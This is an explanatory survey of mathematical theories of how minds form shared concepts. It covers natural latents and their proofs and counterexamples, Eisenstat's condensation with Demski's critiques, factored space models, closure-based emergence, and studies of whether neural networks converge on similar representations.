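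They also suggest that natural latents could help scientists identify which current concepts will survive the next scientific revolution, as Newton's theory had to survive as a special case of general relativity. If the old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and the new one explains everything that connects them, then any natural latent over those parts will still be a function of something in the new theory.

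However, the guarantee can be uninformative. If Bob's model predicts X₂ directly from X₁, with no concepts in between, the theorem still applies, but Alice learns from it only that her concept is a function of the raw data, which she already knew. Even when Bob does have concepts, hers may be spread across several of his in a form that nobody can feasibly decode, so the encoding problem that Chan, Lang and Jenner raised about the earlier theorems remains.

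### Three worked cases

An exact natural latent requires some quantity that you can compute from either observation with certainty:

f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The observations must also be independent of each other once you know the quantity's value. Whether such a quantity exists depends on the probabilities, as three small examples show.

Let S, A and B be independent fair coin tosses, and let X₁ = (S, A) and X₂ = (S, B). Either observation reveals S, and the remaining tosses A and B are independent, so S is an exact natural latent. It carries the one bit that the observations share. Bob might not have a variable for S, though. He could store A and a bit U that records whether S and A differ. Neither U nor A alone gives any information about S, but together they determine it, as the theorem requires.

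Now let X₁ be a fair coin toss and X₂ a copy of it that is wrong a tenth of the time. They share 0.53 bits of information. An exactly redundant variable must satisfy f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for every possible pair of values. All four pairs are possible, so f₁(0) = f₂(0) = f₁(1) = f₂(1), and the variable must be a constant. A constant leaves all 0.53 shared bits unexplained, so no exact natural latent exists. The approximate ones are also poor. For example, X₁ mediates perfectly, but X₂ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it.

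Information theorists encountered this gap half a century ago. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the largest redundant variable, meaning the largest one you can compute exactly from either alone. In 1975, Aaron Wyner defined it instead as the least information about the pair that a mediator can contain. Gács and Körner's quantity is never more than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never less. For the imperfect copy, Gács and Körner's is 0 bits and Wyner's is about 0.87 bits, while the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The three quantities are equal only when an exact natural latent exists, and each is then the latent's entropy, which is one bit for S in the first example.

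The third case is Carol's coin again. Each batch of 1,000 flips pins down the bias to within about 0.016, or better if the coin is very lopsided. The exact bias mediates perfectly, but it is a real number with infinitely many digits, and no finite batch can determine it. The obvious remedy is to round it. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* makes this move with a die, whose bias "to reasonable precision" follows from either of two batches of 1,000 rolls. The two batches of coin flips share about 3.9 bits, and the errors depend on how finely you divide the range of possible biases:

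| Equal intervals | Redundancy error for each batch, in bits | Mediation error, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 2.3 | about 0.01 |

With two intervals, you can nearly always tell from either batch which one the bias is in, but the rounded bias leaves out most of the information the batches share. With a hundred, it captures almost all of that information, but you can't reliably identify the interval from either batch alone. Longer batches don't make both errors vanish. If the batches are a hundred times longer, you can estimate the bias ten times more precisely from each, so intervals a tenth as wide give the same errors as before. Those errors are smaller relative to the information the batches share, which grows by about 3.3 bits.

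This trade-off between the two errors is general. The post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* proves that, among latents that are functions of the observations and have a given entropy, the one with the largest sum of mutual information with each observation is best on both conditions, so only the entropy is left to choose. If it is below the entropy of the largest redundant variable, raising it can improve mediation without worsening redundancy. If it is above the entropy of the smallest mediator, lowering it can improve redundancy without worsening mediation. Between these two values, improving one condition worsens the other. A natural latent exists when the two values are equal or nearly equal.

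Allowing for errors also helps with finite distances, which were a problem for the Telephone Theorem, because you don't have to take a limit or decide in advance how far is far enough. In the earlier example of a system with one stable and one noisy bit, you can read the stable bit exactly from both the first state and the twentieth. By the twentieth state, the noisy bit carries only about 0.0001 bits of information about its starting value, so the stable bit is a natural latent with an error of that size. After a single step, the error is 0.53 bits.

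### More than two observations

With many observations, redundancy can be strong or weak. Strong redundancy means you can recover the latent from any one observation alone. Weak redundancy, which Wentworth and Lorell used at first, means only that you can still recover the latent after leaving out any one observation.

Suppose 24 thermometers measure a temperature, each with a random error half the size of the temperature's typical variation. Any 23 of them give almost as much information about the temperature as all 24, falling short by 0.03 bits, while a single thermometer falls short by 2.14 bits. The temperature is therefore weakly redundant across the thermometers but not strongly redundant. Weak redundancy is easier to satisfy, but the error bounds that follow from it grow with the number of observations. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations, for example by treating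 1,000 die rolls as two observations of 500 rolls each, which usually gives much tighter bounds. If the thermometers are split into two groups of 12, each group falls short of the full set by about half a bit.

One reader objected that the definition doesn't fit ordinary concepts. Children, like the members of countless other groups, resemble one another in ways that people in general do not. A latent that made all individual people independent would have to describe every one of these groups, which is far more than anybody means by "human". Such a latent can still qualify under weak redundancy, because leaving out one person hardly changes what can be learned about children from the rest. Strong redundancy would rule it out, since you can't learn about every group by meeting one person, but then perhaps no latent would satisfy both independence and strong redundancy. Part of the difficulty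 is that somebody has to choose the observations. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the data into X₁ and X₂, usually by place or time. This makes the choice of variables, which people already worried would build in the answer, an explicit assumption.

The theorems so far can only be used to test a latent that somebody has already proposed. To find one, Wentworth and Lorell returned to resampling, with one round instead of many. They redraw every observation at once, each from its distribution given all the others, and treat the redrawn set as the latent. They proved that for three or more observations under strong redundancy, the redrawn set is never much worse than the best natural latent. If some latent has mediation error m and redundancy error r, the redrawn set's errors are at most 9m + 7r.

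A bound like this is also useful when the method fails. For the 24 thermometers, the redrawn set has a redundancy error of 2.13 bits. Therefore, 9m + 7r must be at least 2.13 bits for every other latent for those thermometers, so there is no need to keep looking for a nearly perfect one.

### Latents that the observations don't determine

Many of the latent variables in people's models are quantities that the data never settle completely. Suppose that a cold room fogs your mirror and gives you goose pimples, and that both happen below roughly the same temperature. Once you have seen the mirror, your skin has almost nothing to add about the temperature, and once you have looked at your skin, the mirror has almost nothing to add. You still don't know the temperature. It is a stochastic natural latent, which satisfies the mediation condition and a looser kind of redundancy:

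I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≈ 0 and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≈ 0

For Carol's coin, the exact bias has an infinite redundancy error under the stricter definition, because no batch of flips determines all its digits. Under the looser definition, the error is half a bit, which is how much you learn about the bias from a second batch after seeing the first.

An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, used stochastic natural latents and had a weaker guarantee. Wentworth and Lorell could show only that Bob's latent lets you compute Alice's up to some unrelated random noise. It was also unclear whose probabilities the theorem described. Comparing Λᴬ with Λᴮ requires a joint distribution over both, but each agent's model includes only that agent's own latent. If the observations determine both latents, the shared distribution over observations determines this joint distribution. Otherwise, the comparison requires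 assuming that the latents are connected only through the observations.

Wentworth and Lorell wanted the stronger guarantee without losing the wider range of cases. They conjectured that whenever two observations have a stochastic natural latent with small errors, they also have a deterministic one with errors of similar size, meaning a latent that the observations nearly determine. This is easy to show when the errors are zero, because the table of probabilities for X₁ and X₂ must then fall into separate blocks, with the observations independent inside each block. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and any stochastic one is that label plus irrelevant noise. They offered a $500 bounty for the approximate case in April 2025, and another bounty in May for settling whether an approximately deterministic largest redundant variable always exists.

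They published their own proof in August, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, when nobody else had claimed the first bounty. The proof begins by discarding the value of Λ and drawing a new one from its distribution given X₁ alone, so X₂ adds no information about it once X₁ is known. It then improves this new latent until no error can be reduced without increasing another. At that point, if two values of the latent have overlapping implications about the observations, their implications are identical. Merging such values leaves a latent that the observations determine. In the mirror example, the result would be roughly "cold enough to fog the mirror".

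Two participants in a project of the research group Dovetail were about to try for the bounty but decided instead to work through the published proof, hoping to tighten its bound. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in one step, according to Alfred and Jeremy's *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. The problem was in the redrawing. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had shown in an earlier lemma that redrawing could increase the redundancy error only by a small factor.

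A machine with an alarm and a pressure gauge shows why that is false. On a random day, the alarm rings and the gauge reads high with probability 10c, where c is tiny. With probability c, the alarm rings by mistake while the gauge is normal. On all other days the alarm is silent and the gauge is normal. X₁ is the alarm, X₂ is the gauge, and Λ is whether there is a fault, which is the case exactly when the gauge reads high. The gauge then determines Λ, and the alarm leaves a little uncertainty about it, averaging 4.8c bits. If Λ is redrawn from the alarm alone, the new latent takes the value "fault" ten times out of eleven when the alarm rings, even on days when the gauge is normal. Someone who sees only a normal gauge would hardly ever expect that value, so hearing the alarm tells them a good deal about the new latent. This information averages about c(0.91 log₂(1/c) + 1) bits, which is about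 four times the original error when c is one in a million and nearly eight times when c is one in a trillion. This ratio grows without limit as c shrinks, though very slowly.

This disproves the lemma but not the conjecture, since the original Λ was already a good deterministic latent. It doesn't affect the theorems in *Natural Latents*, because by then Wentworth and Lorell had written the stricter redundancy condition into their definitions. But they could no longer be sure that the stricter definition covers every case the looser one does. In the following months, numerical searches for a counterexample to the conjecture kept finding deterministic latents whose errors were within a factor of two of those of the stochastic latents.

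*Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a new proof in August 2026. The proof compares the sum of the errors, and a comment on the post explains why the sum matters. The imperfect copy from the worked cases shows that there is not always a deterministic latent that mediates at least as well as the stochastic one and has a redundancy error only a few times larger. A latent that reveals X₁ one time in a hundred, at random, and is otherwise blank has a mediation error one per cent below a constant's 0.53 bits and a redundancy error of only 0.005 bits. A deterministic latent that mediates at least as well cannot be constant, and every other function of the two bits has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits in total, a hundred times as much. Making the latent reveal X₁ less often makes the ratio as large as you like. Comparing sums avoids this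 problem because the constant's total error is almost exactly the same as the stochastic latent's.

If the new proof holds, the stricter definition loses little generality when there are two observations. Some caution is reasonable for now, because the first proof also looked complete to its authors after months of work, and its flaw was found only because two outsiders spent days on a single step.

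### When the two minds disagree

All of this assumes that Alice and Bob already assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about everything else. But the AI systems that matter for alignment predict the world better than people do, so they may assign different probabilities than people do even to the observations that define a concept.

Even in the gas example, temperature is not a mediator for every possible mind. Suppose one side of a room started out warm and the other cold, and the air has since evened out. The molecules can now be in only a small fraction of the arrangements that fit the final temperature, because most of those arrangements could not have developed from that starting point. A mind with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the starting conditions could therefore find correlations between two distant pieces of air that the temperature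 doesn't explain. In practice, neither people nor any physically possible AI could trace enough collisions to notice these correlations. It is less obvious that a better predictor of people or economies would find nothing new.

Small disagreements about probabilities can also cause large failures of translation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million random bits. Alice thinks they are always independent, so a constant is an exact natural latent for her. Bob agrees, except that he assigns a probability of 0.001 to X₂ being a copy of X₁. Their probabilities for any event therefore differ by at most 0.001. But Bob has a latent that records the copied string when there is one and is blank otherwise. The strings are exactly independent given this latent, and either string leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is almost an exact natural latent. If Alice and Bob had agreed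 on their predictions, Alice's constant would have determined Bob's latent to within about 0.02 bits. Instead, it leaves about 1,000 bits of uncertainty, because Bob assigns a 0.001 probability to a copy that would contain a million bits.

Wentworth and Lorell call this weakness the tiny mixtures problem. They reply that Alice and Bob make different predictions, so they could in principle settle the question by experiment. Here Alice and Bob would need to look at about a thousand pairs of strings. But if Bob's probability were one in a billion and the strings correspondingly longer, they might never find out, and their concepts would differ just as much. So the theorems still hold approximately when the mediation and redundancy conditions are only approximately met, but not, in general, when the two minds only approximately agree.

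One way to avoid comparing probabilities is to use the lengths of computer programs. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, is an idealised method of learning that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. The matching measure of information is Kolmogorov complexity. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest that does so when it has y as an input. A string λ then mediates between two pieces of data x₁ and x₂ if, for someone who has λ, describing them together saves almost nothing over describing them separately:

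K(x₁ | λ) + K(x₂ | λ) ≈ K(x₁, x₂ | λ)

A latent λ is redundant if K(λ | x₁) and K(λ | x₂) are both small. For example, two long books of random digits might begin with the same thousand digits. Those digits are a natural latent, because a very short program can copy them from either book and the rest of one book doesn't help to describe the rest of the other.

The proof that a mediator determines anything redundant still works almost unchanged, because program lengths obey the same inequalities as entropies, up to small terms that grow with the logarithm of the lengths. Alice and Bob now need only the same data and don't have to agree on any probabilities. The definition also applies to a single pair of objects, so nobody has to consider how else they might have turned out. Wentworth and Lorell took up this version in a July 2024 post, *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, which presents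 natural latents as Schelling points for communication, meaning choices that two parties can settle on without conferring.

But program length depends on the programming language. If Alice and Bob measure it in different languages, their figures can differ by the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That length is fixed, so it hardly matters for a concept that takes millions of bits to describe, but it could exceed the whole description of a concept that takes a few hundred. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, because no program can find the shortest description of every string. Checking these conditions on real data would therefore require a cruder measure, such as the size of a compressed file, and the theorem doesn't show how much error that would add.

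## Condensation and other theories of concepts

A natural latent is a single variable that captures what a set of observations have in common, but everyday concepts vary in scope. In a furniture shop, "furniture" applies to everything, "chair" to part of the stock, and a particular scratch belongs to one chair. In "Condensation: a theory of concepts" (2025), Sam Eisenstat asks how a mind should divide its knowledge into many such pieces, and when two minds would divide it the same way.

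### From compression to condensation

Claude Shannon's information theory is about recording everything as briefly as possible. If most of the visitors to a birdwatcher's feeder are starlings, she can shorten her diary of visits by naming the bird only when it isn't a starling. Shannon proved that no code can have an average length below the entropy of what it records, and modern methods come very close to that limit. But they encode all the entries together, so a reader who wants to know whether a robin came on Tuesday usually has to decode the whole diary.

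Abram Demski's review of Eisenstat's paper, *Condensation*, explains the alternative with an information desk. The clerks have a set of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. Shelf space doesn't matter, so the only aim is to minimize the amount of text the clerk has to fetch. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics, for example, both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook explained them, a visitor who asked about both would get the explanation twice. If the explanation is in a third notebook with both labels, the clerk fetches it only once.

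In Eisenstat's mathematics, the questions are represented by variables X₁, …, Xₙ with a known joint distribution, and the notebooks by latent variables. For each set A of the Xᵢ, a latent Y(A) contributes to the variables in A and no others. Many of these latents may be constants, like empty notebooks. The main rule is that the latents contributing to each Xᵢ must together determine it exactly.

The cost of answering a set of questions B is its conditioned score:

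score(B) = Σ H( Y(A) | all wider latents )

The sum runs over every A that overlaps B. The wider latents are those that contribute to everything in A and to something else. A clerk who fetches a notebook always fetches the wider ones too, so the narrower notebook can leave out whatever they already contain. The score is never lower than H(X_B), the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every set of questions.

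### An example with three shops

Suppose three shops each write a note at the end of the day, recording whether it rained and whether the shop's own till balanced. Shops 1 and 2 are on the same street, and they also record whether roadworks closed it. If these five facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, notes 1 and 2 contain three bits each, note 3 contains two, and the three notes together contain five.

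Someone could keep all five facts in one combined file, or keep the three notes separately. The condensed arrangement files the rain under all three shops, the roadworks under shops 1 and 2, and each till under its own shop. The table gives the number of bits a clerk has to read:

| Question | Information in the answer | Combined file | Separate notes | Condensed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
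| Note 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Notes 1 and 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Notes 1 and 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| All three notes | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

The condensed arrangement costs the minimum every time, so it is a perfect condensation.

The same notes have no exact natural latent under strong redundancy. The rain is the only information that every note reveals, but it doesn't mediate between them, because notes 1 and 2 still share a bit about the roadworks once you know whether it rained. Under weak redundancy, the rain and the roadworks together form a natural latent. This latent contains the right information but combines it into one variable, so it doesn't show that the roadworks have no bearing on shop 3. You could find that out by looking for a natural latent for each pair of shops, whereas condensation shows all at once which notes share which information.

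A strong natural latent always yields a perfect condensation, in which the latent is filed under all the variables and each variable is filed under itself. A perfect condensation always yields a weak natural latent, which consists of everything filed under more than one variable. The shops example has a perfect condensation but no strong natural latent. A weak natural latent can also exist without a perfect condensation. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coin tosses, and X₃ records whether they differ. Any two of the variables determine the third, so the complete set of values is a weak natural latent, though not a helpful one. If the three variables are filed separately, reading all of them takes three bits, although they contain only two. If each coin is also filed under X₃ and the separate record of X₃ is dropped, reading everything takes two bits, but reading X₃ alone takes two bits instead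 of one. No arrangement achieves the minimum for every question.

These differences disappear when there are only two given variables, and a perfect condensation then exists exactly when an exact natural latent does. The coin toss with an imperfect copy has no exact natural latent, so it has no perfect condensation either.

### When two condensations correspond

Suppose two people condense the same given variables, one using latents Y and the other using latents Z. For each set A, let Y↑A be Y(A) together with all the wider Y latents, and let Z↑A be the same for Z. By Eisenstat's theorem, if both condensations are perfect, Y↑A and Z↑A determine each other for every A.

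The theorem has to compare bundles because single latents can differ between two people. For shops 1 and 2, one person might file "roadworks closed the street", while the other files "either it rained or roadworks closed the street, but not both". Neither statement alone determines whether the other is true, but anyone who also knows whether it rained can work out each from the other.

The match survives small errors. Suppose every score in both condensations is within ε bits of its minimum, and let A consist of X₁ and X₂. Everything in Y↑A contributes to X₁, and any part of it that X₁ leaves uncertain adds to the excess score for X₁, so at most ε bits are uncertain. The same is true for X₂. The latents in Z↑A mediate between X₁ and X₂ with an error of at most ε, because any information that the two variables still shared would be stored twice. So Z↑A is nearly a mediator and Y↑A is nearly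 redundant. By the theorem behind natural latents, Z↑A then leaves at most 3ε bits of uncertainty about Y↑A. Each further variable in A adds another 2ε, so for k variables

H(Y↑A | Z↑A) ≤ (2k − 1)ε

With an excess of 0.01 bits, the uncertainty is at most 0.03 bits for a concept that covers two variables, and about 2 bits for one that covers a hundred. Eisenstat's more general version, which he calls the objectivity theorem, allows a slightly larger bundle on one side, which can include information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. The error then depends on how well the given variables determine the latents, and on how much dependence the wider latents leave unexplained.

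Both people must assign the same probabilities to the same given variables. Natural latents need the same assumption in the two-variable case, so the tiny mixtures problem applies here too. The choice of variables also matters. If shops 1 and 2 wrote a joint note, the roadworks would be a detail of that note rather than a separate concept. Eisenstat avoids calling the given variables "observations" because dividing up what you observe already imposes a conceptual scheme. Demski prefers to think of them as the questions somebody cares about, which leaves open whether an AI and a person would care about the same questions.

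Demski reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat is more interested in what particular minds have in common. But Demski points out that there is also a correct set of latents under the mathematics of condensation, up to relabelling, once the variables are fixed and a good condensation exists.

### Demski's reservations

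Demski finds condensation exciting, but he thinks it fits its subject more loosely than information theory fits its own. Shannon's limit is useful partly because real codes nearly reach it. A condensation may not be able to get close to its minimum score, as with the two coins and the record of whether they differ.

Actual notebooks may fall short of a good theoretical score. Jeremy Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* shows this by replacing latent variables with strings that a program can look up. Suppose the data are 1,000 random bits, of which 70 per cent are ones. A good compression method needs about 881 bits for the whole sequence, because it encodes many bits together. But a string that holds one bit can't be shorter than one bit, so filing each bit separately takes 1,000. Filing the bits in groups of ten recovers most of the saving, but anyone who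 wants a single bit then has to read about nine. Gillen mentions a remedy of Eisenstat's, possibly unfinished, in which the top-level program assigns probabilities to the other strings and the score counts each string's improbability instead of its length. He adds that most useful concepts are bigger than one bit, so the simpler version works in most of the cases he has tried.

Demski also considers condensation a poor model of cognition. It measures how much must be read but not how much thinking that takes, so a short notebook scores well even if it would take a million years to decode. The labelling system is also artificial. If a clerk could treat "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as one question with its own notebook, the library that minimizes reading would hold a separate compressed answer to every possible question, and shared concepts would have no purpose. Penalizing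 shelf space would make them useful again, because repeating the same material in many notebooks takes up room. Demski suggests studying the trade-off between reading and shelf space.

The correspondence theorem depends on these labelling rules, and Demski finds it hard to justify them except by the results they produce. In *Condensation and relevance*, a follow-up from January 2026, he compares the labels to a library's card catalogue. Some information is easy to look up, such as a person's age from the birthdate on an identity card, but other information is spread out, such as the subject of a photograph, which you can tell only by taking in the whole image.

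Condensation also lacks a method for finding the latents. The score can rank proposed arrangements, but n given variables have 2ⁿ − 1 possible scopes, which is 255 for eight variables and more than 10¹⁵ for fifty.

### Concepts that need many observations

In a perfect condensation, every latent that contributes to a given variable can be determined from that variable. Most concepts don't meet this condition. Gillen's other example is a picture of two red squares on a black background. A sensible condensation has one string for the idea of a red square, one for each particular square, one for the background colour, and a program that combines them. Describing a whole square this way takes only slightly more bits than the minimum. Describing a single red pixel is wasteful, because it requires the program and two of the strings.

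The coin with unknown bias has the same problem. If each flip is a given variable and the shared latent is the bias rounded to one of twenty intervals, answering a question about one flip takes about five bits, although the flip contains only one. Grouping the flips into two batches of 1,000 reduces the excess to about one bit at most. Wentworth and Lorell recommend this kind of grouping, but it requires knowing which flips belong together.

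In *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, Eisenstat takes a different approach and defines an almost perfect condensation by three conditions. There must not be too many latents. Given the wider latents, each latent must be nearly determined by a large enough number of the variables it contributes to. The latents must also be nearly independent, apart from what they share through wider latents. His example is a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. One sum reveals little about either die, but each die contributes to many sums, which together reveal its bias.

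If no two latents contribute to nearly the same variables, the latents of two almost perfect condensations should match one to one. Even without this condition, a small set of latents in one condensation determines each latent in the other. Eisenstat outlines these results without full proofs and would like less artificial examples than the dice.

Separation fails in some natural cases. Consider a walk of 1,000 steps, each forwards or backwards at random. You could summarise it by recording the position after 500 steps, then after 250 and 750, and so on, halving the intervals each time. Another person might start at step 400 and divide the rest differently. Both summaries have exactly the right independence properties, because given the position at any step, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones. But the position at step 500 may have no single counterpart in the other summary,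 so you would have to estimate it from a few of that summary's finer records. Eisenstat doesn't know whether a closer match is possible. He raises the same question about the Ising model, a simplified magnet that at its critical temperature forms large regions containing smaller islands, which contain still smaller ones.

Wentworth expects concepts to form clumps with gaps between them, but the random walk has no such gaps. People can summarise it equally well in many slightly different ways, and each summary can be translated only piecemeal into another. If many things people care about have structure at every scale, there might still be too many good condensations of them for a rough indication to identify one.

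### Factored space models

Condensation starts from a probability distribution and looks for a good set of latents. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) addresses the more basic problem of how one causal model can include variables at different levels of abstraction. Researchers usually draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and use a rule called d-separation to read off which variables are independent. This fails when one variable is a function of others. Let X be the energies of all the molecules in a gas, Y their average, and Z a noisy thermometer reading of Y. Once you know Y, learning X doesn't help you predict Z. Once you know X, learning Y doesn't help either, because X determines Y. But X and Y together do help you predict Z, and no causal graph has exactly this pattern of independences.

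The alternative is to start with a list of independent factors and treat every variable as a function of them. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent under every probability distribution that keeps the factors independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, once the histories are adjusted for the dependence that conditioning creates. For example, if the factors are two fair coin flips, the result of the first is independent of whether the two results differ. But if the second coin is biased, knowing that the results differ is evidence about the first. The two variables are not structurally independent, because both have the first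 coin in their histories.

The theory takes the factors as given and provides a test for independence, not a way to discover abstractions. Any distribution has a trivial model with a single factor, and it may have many other models. The theory also treats all functions of the factors equally. A gas's average energy has the same status as the energy of every seventh molecule, so choosing the useful function requires another principle, such as mediation or a low score.

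### Levels that run like software

Fernando Rosas and colleagues offer a principle of this kind in *Software in the natural world* (2024). A programmer can ignore the electrons in a computer, and Rosas and colleagues ask when other systems, such as living organisms, have a similarly self-contained level of description.

Let X be a detailed process that unfolds over time, and let Z be a summary of its state at each moment. The summary is informationally closed if

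I(Z's future ; X's past | Z's past) = 0

so that someone who has been following Z gains nothing by looking at the details. Suppose a disease spreads through a crowd in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. The numbers of infected and immune people are then closed, because knowing who is infected would not improve a forecast of those numbers. If a few people meet far more others than the rest do, it matters whether they are the ones infected, and the numbers are no longer closed.

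Rosas and colleagues also define causal closure, which means roughly that you can control the system at the level of the summary without knowing the details. They define computational closure using the ε-machine, a model that merges all histories leading to the same forecast into a single state. A summary is computationally closed if you can get its ε-machine by merging states in the ε-machine of the detailed process. According to the review *Emergence* (2025), Rosas and colleagues showed that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both are stricter than computational closure. The review's author is unsure how any of them relates to novelty, which is also commonly used to define emergence.

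Natural latents describe what different parts of a system share, while closure is a test of whether a summary's current value is enough to predict its future values. A gas's total energy passes because it never changes. A summary that assigns every state the same value also passes, as does a complete description of every molecule, so closure doesn't determine how much detail to keep. The theory takes the detailed process and its probabilities as given. You could test every way of grouping the states of a small system, but even ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways. For much larger systems, someone needs a good guess at the summary before the test is useful.

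## Whether different learning systems form the same concepts

The theorems about natural latents and condensation show when two minds' concepts would correspond, but not which concepts a trained system will learn. Researchers study that by comparing what happens inside different neural networks. They have found many similarities, but they disagree about how deep the similarities are and whether the structure of the world explains them.

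### How to compare two networks

When a neural network processes a photograph or a sentence, each layer turns it into a list of numbers called a representation or embedding. To compare two networks, researchers look at how each one relates different inputs to one another. Comparing the lists entry by entry is useless because they can differ in length and the order of their entries is arbitrary.

The simplest measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. Give both networks the same collection of inputs. For each input i, let Nᴬ(i) be the k others whose representations are closest to it in network A, and let Nᴮ(i) be the same for network B. The score is the average over all inputs of

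|Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

If k is 10 and the networks agree on two of a beagle photograph's ten nearest neighbours, that photograph scores 0.2. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks' complete tables of similarities between inputs. It depends on distances across the whole collection, while nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close together.

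Researchers can also look for a linear map that converts one network's representations into another's. In model stitching, they run an input through the early layers of one network, apply such a map, and feed the result into the later layers of the other. If the combined network still performs well, the two networks hold compatible information at the point where they join. But a flexible map can make networks look more alike than they are. A linear map from lists of 1,024 numbers can usually fit any 1,000 examples perfectly, so researchers need to test the map on inputs they didn't use to fit it.

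Two networks can score high on any of these measures and still have different concepts. Suppose one network stores a gear's speed and temperature as two separate numbers, and another stores their sum and their difference. Apart from a change of scale, the distances between gears are the same in both networks, so they get perfect scores for overlap and CKA. A linear map also converts one network's numbers into the other's exactly. Yet the second network has no separate number for speed, so these measures can show that two networks hold the same information without showing that they share concepts.

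Comparing sparse features comes closer to testing for shared concepts. Researchers describe each representation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, then look for entries in two networks' dictionaries that respond to the same inputs. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) explains the underlying assumption that the world has many features but only a few are present in any one observation. For example, if most gears are either stationary or at room temperature, storing speed and temperature separately usually takes one non-zero number, while storing their sum and difference takes two. Sparsity therefore gives a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the information.

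Even when two networks have matching features, the match may not show what either network represents. In an example from philosophy, something in the mind responds to horses and also to cows on dark nights. It might represent horses and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Telling which is correct is called the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores based on correlations cannot solve it. Two networks that respond to the same inputs may have the same concept or just make the same mistakes.

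### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known claim of convergence in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and under the hypothesis, better models recover more of that world.

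Huh and colleagues used nearest-neighbour overlap on photographs of places to compare 78 vision models that differed in design, training goal and dataset. The models that did well on a broad set of visual tasks had similar representations, while weak models differed more from one another. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the pictures. More detailed captions also improved the match.

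However, the scores for pictures and captions reached only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours among about a thousand items, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01, so the similarity is far above chance. But the models disagree about more than eight of every ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so general-purpose models have fewer options. Larger models are also more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which makes complicated representations unique to one model less likely.

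They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Consider a model that learns to tell events that happened close together from events picked at random. Its best representation f makes the product of two events' vectors equal to

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring close together, and c is a constant. If thunder and lightning coincide eight times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is 3 bits. Now suppose that one model learns from a camera, another from a microphone, and each device gives every event its own distinct signal. The two models will end up with the same table of products, because the way you record events doesn't change how often they coincide.

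Real cameras and microphones lose information, so the proof doesn't apply to them exactly. Huh and colleagues accept that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Calling the result a model of reality is also a problem because, as *Reality and Practice* points out, the representation in the proof captures only how often things occur together in the process that generates the data. If people photograph weddings more than drains, a model trained on their photographs will learn the statistics of what people photograph. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' embeddings align but rejects the Platonic explanation. A probability distribution over events is not itself a representation, so it is hard to see how representations could converge to it.

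### What survives correction for model size

Bigger models can also get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. The first is width, the number of entries in each representation. If two networks output only independent random numbers, d of them for each of n inputs, their ordinary CKA score will be about d/(n + d), when it should be zero. For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.2 if the networks output 256 numbers per input and 0.89 if they output 8,192. The numbers in a real representation are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

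The other reason is that deeper networks have more layers to compare. Researchers rarely know which layers of two networks should match, so they usually compare every pair and report the highest score. A network with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will look better than the highest of 50.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They match each picture with the wrong caption, recalculate the score including the search for the best layers, and repeat this many times. If τ is a threshold that shuffled scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, the corrected score is

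(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s, the original score, is below τ. A score of 0.6 falls to 0.2 if the threshold is 0.5.

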